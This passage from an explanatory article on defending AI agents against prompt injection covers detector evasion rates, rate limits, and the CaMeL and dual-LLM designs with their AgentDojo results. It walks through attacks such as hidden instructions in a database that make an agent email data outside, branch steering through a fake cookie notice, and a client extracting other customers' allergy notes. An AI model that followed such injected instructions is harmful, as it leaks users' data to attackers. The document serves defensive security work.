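| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, come from VentureBeat. The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row, probably because p differs between scenarios. Suppose 98 of 100 agents resist an attack completely and the other two fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.2%, so the formula predicts that attackers will break 86% of the agents after 1,000 attempts on each.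 The correct figure is 2%, because attackers will break the two weak agents and never the other 98.

A published average gives an individual operator limited reassurance. The retailer has one agent and can't tell from the average whether that agent is among the weak ones. Results also depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, for example, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

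Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help attackers. An attacker who adjusts each message in response to the last refusal may become more likely to succeed with every attempt. Once someone finds a message that works, others can copy it, as visitors to the Chevrolet dealership's website copied each other's ideas. The model's failure rate on that message may then be close to 100% until the operator or the model's developer fixes the problem.

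By contrast, a correct check in the runtime makes p zero for any action outside P(u), so repeated attempts also fail. The calculation matters for everything the check doesn't cover, including the agent's replies and bad decisions within P(u).

### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a separate model that labels text as harmless or as a likely attack. It looks for signs of manipulation, whereas a topic classifier judges whether a message is relevant. The detector can screen messages before the agent reads them or check the agent's output afterwards.

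Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors against their own automated attack, which got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile and read like routine company policies. A detector strict enough to block them would also block many legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

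Newer safeguards seem to stop more attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the newer ones. Anthropic designed both the safeguards and the attacker, so an outside team might find more weaknesses.

Detectors also wrongly flag honest customers, who vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose the retailer's detector catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will correctly flag 180 of the 20,000 messages a day and wrongly flag 198, so more than half of the flagged messages will come from honest customers.

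The retailer therefore shouldn't close an account after one flag. It could answer a flagged message with a fixed menu of actions, which would let an honest customer continue and give an attacker little to exploit. It also shouldn't reveal the detector's score or the phrase that caused the flag, because an attacker could use either to improve the next attempt.

### Rate limits and suspended accounts

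A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given time, which can make some automated attacks impractical. Nasr and colleagues cite one method that uses 500 rounds of 512 queries to find a single short attack text. At 100 messages a day, those 256,000 queries would take seven years.

But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could send them in under three days. The limit should therefore apply to something hard to replace, such as an account with a verified payment card. A limit on each conversation is almost useless, since anyone can start a new conversation. For anonymous visitors, the retailer can limit each network address, but several honest customers may share one and an attacker may use many.

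If the retailer uses a commercial model, attackers can also buy access to the same model, write a similar system prompt and look for an attack that works. Attacks in the contest often worked on other models too, and practising on the same model is even more useful. An attacker who finds an attack this way might then need to send only a few messages to the retailer's agent. Keeping the exact prompt and tools private makes such practice less accurate, but the retailer should assume that they will leak.

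Suspension works best together with a detector. Suppose an attack succeeds against the model 1% of the time, the detector catches 90% of attempts, and the retailer closes an account once its staff have confirmed a flagged attack. If the two defences fail independently, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past both. The attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average and loses about 900 accounts. An attacker who designs a text to fool both at once, as Nasr and colleagues did, will need far fewer attempts.

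Critics object that none of this gives a guarantee. Willison counts a 99% effective defence as a failure. That standard is right for forbidden actions, because the runtime can block them completely. For what the agent says, making attacks harder is worthwhile even if some succeed. Wallace and colleagues compare such safeguards to spam filters and browser warnings about dangerous websites, which are useful even though they miss some cases.

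How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At 5 cents an attempt and p = 0.1%, a success costs 50 euros, so a fraudulent refund of 240 euros on Dana's desk would be profitable. If phone verification and lost accounts raise the cost to 50 cents an attempt, a success costs 500 euros and the fraud no longer pays. But if the attacker can reuse the same message for ten refunds, the fraud is profitable again. The retailer can prevent this by limiting the number of automatic refunds per account and the total it refunds automatically each day, and having employees review the rest.

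The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot, because that person may enjoy the attempts and needs only one success. The retailer can keep logs of what its agent wrote, and quickly block a successful message once it starts to spread.

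## CaMeL and related designs: separating the plan from untrusted data

Training a model to rank instructions makes it less likely to follow hostile text. Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. That model commits to a plan based only on the user's request before the agent opens emails, web pages and other outside text, so this text cannot add a step.

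The four remaining patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work this way. Since they guard mainly against third parties, the first example has an honest user. Priya, who works for the furniture retailer, asks an internal assistant to send the supplier the warranty form for a broken desk, using the address in the supplier's latest email. A third party may have hidden instructions in that email.

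### Four patterns

In plan-then-execute, the loosest of the four, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text:

1. `get_last_email("supplier")`
2. `get_document("warranty-5512")`
3. `send_email(to = ?, text = ?, attachment = the document)`

The runtime runs only these three calls. A hidden instruction can't make the assistant delete files or pay an invoice, because neither is in the plan. But the model reads the email before it fills in the blanks, so the instruction can still change the recipient and the wording. If Priya had typed the address in the request, the plan would have contained it from the start.

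Limiting an agent to a few harmless-looking tools may not prevent harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits only to searching for and moving files. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce gives each piece of outside text to a separate model call that has no tools and can return only a very limited answer. To summarise 200 reviews of a desk, the retailer could ask three questions about each review, whether it praises the price, the assembly and the look, and accept only yes or no to each. Ordinary code then counts the answers. A malicious review can produce three false yeses, but its writer could have achieved that with a normal favourable review. The malicious review can't affect how the agent reads the other 199 or put a sentence into the summary. The pattern suits only jobs that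 break up into many small, similar questions.

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-LLM design, which Willison (2023) proposed for personal assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. When the quarantined model finds the supplier's address in an email, the privileged model receives only a name for it, such as `$ADDRESS`, and uses that name in the call to send the form. Ordinary software substitutes the real address when it runs the call. The privileged model never reads the supplier's email, so instructions in that email can't reach it. An injected instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and Priya's form would then go to the attacker.

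In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program:

```
email   = get_last_email("supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where do warranty claims go?",
                                email, answer_type = EmailAddress)
form    = get_document("warranty-5512")
send_email(to = address, attachment = form)
```

An instruction in the email can still change `address`. If the program contains a condition, the instruction may also determine which branch runs. For example, Priya might ask the assistant to send the form only if the supplier hasn't already closed the claim. A false statement in the email could then stop the assistant from sending it. The advantage over the dual-LLM design is that ordinary software can determine from the program that the recipient came from an email, and apply a rule for such recipients.

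### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") adds such rules to code-then-execute. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which also pointed out the wrong-address problem in the dual-LLM design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and describes the system, which handles a request as follows:

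1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter breaks the program into a tree of small operations and runs them one by one. It leaves out risky parts of the language, such as loops with no fixed end, and the program can affect the outside world only through the operator's tools.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in the format that the program specifies.
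4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the operator's policy for that tool, which allows or refuses the call.

The quarantined model's task is easier, so the model can be smaller and cheaper. Willison notes that it could run on the user's computer, in which case the company supplying the privileged model would never see the emails.

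The labels have to follow the data through every step. If the program computes a value z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Under the second rule, combined data can have fewer permitted readers than either source. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a command-line system with similar labels, users A, B and C may read one piece of data and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read anything derived from both.

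*SPA* (2026) explains that the two parts of the label support different kinds of rule. A confidentiality rule stops sensitive data from reaching people who aren't allowed to have it. An integrity rule stops untrustworthy data from influencing an important action, for example by requiring that the recipient of a payment come from a trusted source.

In CaMeL, a policy is a short Python function that receives the proposed call and the labels on its arguments. It returns a decision and a reason, according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*. The retailer's policy for email could be:

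```
policy for send_email(to, attachment):
    if to is in readers(attachment): allow
    otherwise: refuse
```

Suppose the warranty form's permitted readers are the retailer's staff and the supplier's registered addresses. If an injected instruction substitutes the attacker's address, the policy blocks the call even if the attack goes undetected. The attacker could still divert the form to the wrong department at the supplier, because the policy allows every registered address.

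An operator can also set the policy to prompt the user about an unknown address instead of refusing. This helps when a supplier has a new address, as long as the prompts are rare enough that people keep reading them.

This protection depends on the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL without policies still separates the two models but does not check the flow of data. Without policies, CaMeL would send Priya's form to the attacker, as the dual-LLM design would.

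### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, which simulates office, messaging, banking and travel work. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 35 attacker goals. Researchers hide an attacker's instruction in data the agent will read, then record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote published results in which CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the ordinary tasks and no attack succeeded. When they ran GPT-4o without any defence, it completed 83.0% of the tasks, but 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the drop of about 29 percentage points in completed tasks is a rough estimate. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output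 tokens as an ordinary agent.

Later tests found lower completion rates. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on GPT-4.1. It completed 40.4% of the ordinary tasks, and 0.4% of the attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both papers present competing systems, so their researchers had less reason than CaMeL's own to tune it to perform well. Still, nobody has reported that CaMeL is as useful as an ordinary agent.

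The security results are good, but AgentDojo is no longer a hard test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, a language model that deletes suspicious text from tool results. With GPT-4o, it stopped every attack too, and the agent completed 74% of the tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two newer models resisted a standard AgentDojo attack in all 20 banking trials with no defence.

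The better argument for CaMeL is therefore its structure. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks get past filters, but an attacker's email can't instruct a privileged model that never receives it, however the email is worded. This holds only if the interpreter keeps the email out.

### Where the separation fails

An operator can lose this protection by letting one agent give work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a team of three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

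The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's privileged model treats whatever it receives as the user's request, so it followed the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. Each agent kept outside text away from its own planner, but the text became a trusted request when one agent passed it to the next.

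The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two separate parts. One holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't read. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model and no data-flow policies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

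| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, every attack that got through CaMeL used the gap between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero without a defence may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

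Agents that operate a computer through its screen normally look at the screen after every click, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

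It also gave attackers many branches to choose from, a problem that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. A policy can't easily prevent this, because "click at this point on the screen" lacks the clear, testable meaning of an instruction like "send this document to this address".

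### When the client is the attacker

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injection in the user's own prompt. CaMeL has the same limit, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises it for assuming that the user's first message is harmless.

That assumption is reasonable for a personal email assistant, which has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it. Behind a public API, the agent may have access to every customer's records, and the client may want them. The person who sets the task and the operator who writes the policy are also always separate on a public API. Hempel and colleagues distinguish these two roles but treat them as one party in their own work, noting that separating them would bring attacks by the user into scope.

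A hostile client doesn't have to inject anything into the plan, because the client's request is what the plan is made from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a booking assistant. A customer, here called Robin, asks for a table for six at 6pm and adds, as if it were a dietary preference, a request for a list of the allergies that earlier customers recorded. The privileged model might write this program:

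```
table   = find_table(people = 6, time = "18:00")
booking = book_table(table)
notes   = read_allergies(customer = "all")
list    = ask_quarantined_model("List these allergies", notes)
reply(booking, list)
```

The program does exactly what the user asked, so separating the plan from outside text is no help. A well-trained model might refuse to write the third line, but a dependable refusal has to come from policies that use the identity in Robin's verified login:

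```
policy for read_allergies(customer):
    if customer is session.user: allow
    otherwise: refuse

policy for reply(content):
    if session.user is in readers(content): allow
    otherwise: refuse
```

The interpreter would then process the program like this:

1. It finds and books the table, which Robin is entitled to do.
2. Before `read_allergies`, it runs the first policy. The program asks for all customers, but the session belongs to Robin, so the policy refuses.
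3. The program stops. The runtime confirms the booking and tells Robin that the assistant can't show other customers' records.

Suppose the operator had forgotten the first policy. Each allergy note has two permitted readers, the customer it describes and the kitchen. For notes from two or more customers, the only reader in every set is the kitchen:

{Ana, kitchen} ∩ {Ben, kitchen} ∩ … = {kitchen}.

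The list that the quarantined model makes from the notes has the same label, so the second policy would stop the agent from showing it to Robin. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the agent's final reply to the user. For the second policy to apply, the operator must therefore treat the reply as a tool call with its own policy.

The table is already booked when the refusal comes. That is harmless here, but some jobs do harm if they stop halfway. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a program before any of it runs. For instance, it can reject a plan to disconnect a computer from the network if the plan has no approval step. Rules about particular values or readers, including both of Robin's, can still be checked only when the program runs.

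### Requests that the policy misses

Robin can get somebody else's data even when the two policies work as written. Suppose the operator's policy for `read_allergies` lets everyone in a party see the party's allergies, so that whoever orders the food can take them into account. If Robin books a table for two, names John as the other guest and asks about the party's allergies, the assistant reads John's note and shows it to Robin.

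The labels and the interpreter are correct, but the list of readers comes from a booking that Robin wrote. Robin has therefore used the request to enlarge P(u), the set of permitted actions. The operator can fix this by adding John to the party only after he accepts an invitation from his own account.

A ready-made policy can fail in a simpler way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent send data out if either the call comes from a trusted context or every recipient may read the data. The first condition lets an honest user deliberately share a private document. But the design treats Robin's request as trusted, so the allergy list could pass under the first condition even though Robin may not read it. An operator with untrusted clients should keep only the second condition.

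A client can also try to learn a secret without the assistant displaying it. Suppose the operator had relied on the reply policy alone, and Robin asked for a table at 6pm if John has a nut allergy and at 7pm otherwise. The confirmation would contain only a time, but that would reveal the answer. The interpreter should label the time as depending on John's note in both cases. Garby and colleagues, whose criticism Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss this dependence when the program skips a branch. A 7pm booking might therefore go through and show that John has no allergy. If the interpreter refused the 6pm booking, Robin could infer that John has one.

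The safest course is to keep the assistant from reading John's note. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the access its user has, and expect no loss of usefulness. Finding a free table is an exception because it depends on other people's bookings. The operator can put that search inside `find_table` and have it return only free times.

These limits on access, then, provide most of the protection against a hostile client, and a simple agent with a check on every tool call could have them too. CaMeL's labels add protection when each call is acceptable alone but the combination is not. For example, a restaurant employee may need to read customers' allergies and to email customers. A rule applied to each call separately would allow both, so the employee could email one customer's allergies to another. A rule about who may read the data would block that email, even if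 the employee had first asked the assistant to rewrite the allergy notes as a poem.

### Flexibility and labour

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent can't easily change its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read some data. In other cases, one agent returned data for nearby dates when it couldn't find any for the requested dates. The program continued because the model that wrote it never received the result.

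AgentDojo's tasks largely fail to measure this drawback. Li, Wen and colleagues report in *AgentDyn* (2026) that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL completed none of them in their tests with GPT-4o. The new tasks also include helpful instructions in outside text, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. A design that takes no new steps from outside text will ignore these instructions as well as the attacks.

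CaMeL still lowers task completion with better planning models, but by less. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The operator also has to write and maintain the policies. A company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, which Tallam and Miller call policy sprawl. The operator must document the exact format of each tool's output as well, because the privileged model hasn't seen an example when it writes the code to read that output.

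Labels can also become so strict that they are useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "label explosion", in which every value eventually depends on everything. The usual remedy is a controlled exception, such as letting `find_table` publish free times worked out from private bookings, but someone has to make sure that each exception reveals no more than intended. Strict rules without exceptions can block legitimate actions. In *aiAuthZ*, an allowlist of payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, which cut the completion rate for ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80%.

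Some newer systems give up part of the guarantee to avoid these drawbacks. KAIROS lets an agent work normally but holds back any effect that its policy doesn't settle, such as a changed file, until a language model or a person has reviewed it. On AgentDojo, 2.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. This may suit a programmer's assistant, but it is less attractive where a client can retry thousands of times, because the reviewing model can make mistakes.

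Adoption of the stricter designs appears limited. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments* calls CaMeL and the dual-LLM design promising but reports that no mainstream agent runtime had yet adopted either. But the company Sequrity.ai says in *Single vs Dual LLM* that it used the dual-LLM architecture as the starting point for its agents.

For the furniture retailer, whether to use CaMeL depends on whose text each agent reads. The returns agent reads mainly Dana's messages and the retailer's own records. CaMeL would treat Dana's messages as trusted, so it would make the agent less flexible and the retailer would still rely on the permission checks in `get_order` and `file_return`. Priya's assistant reads email from strangers and can send documents outside the company, so a single successful injection could expose confidential files. It also has few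 enough tools that a developer could write careful policies for all of them. CaMeL is worth the lost flexibility there, provided Priya can do the occasional unusual job by hand.
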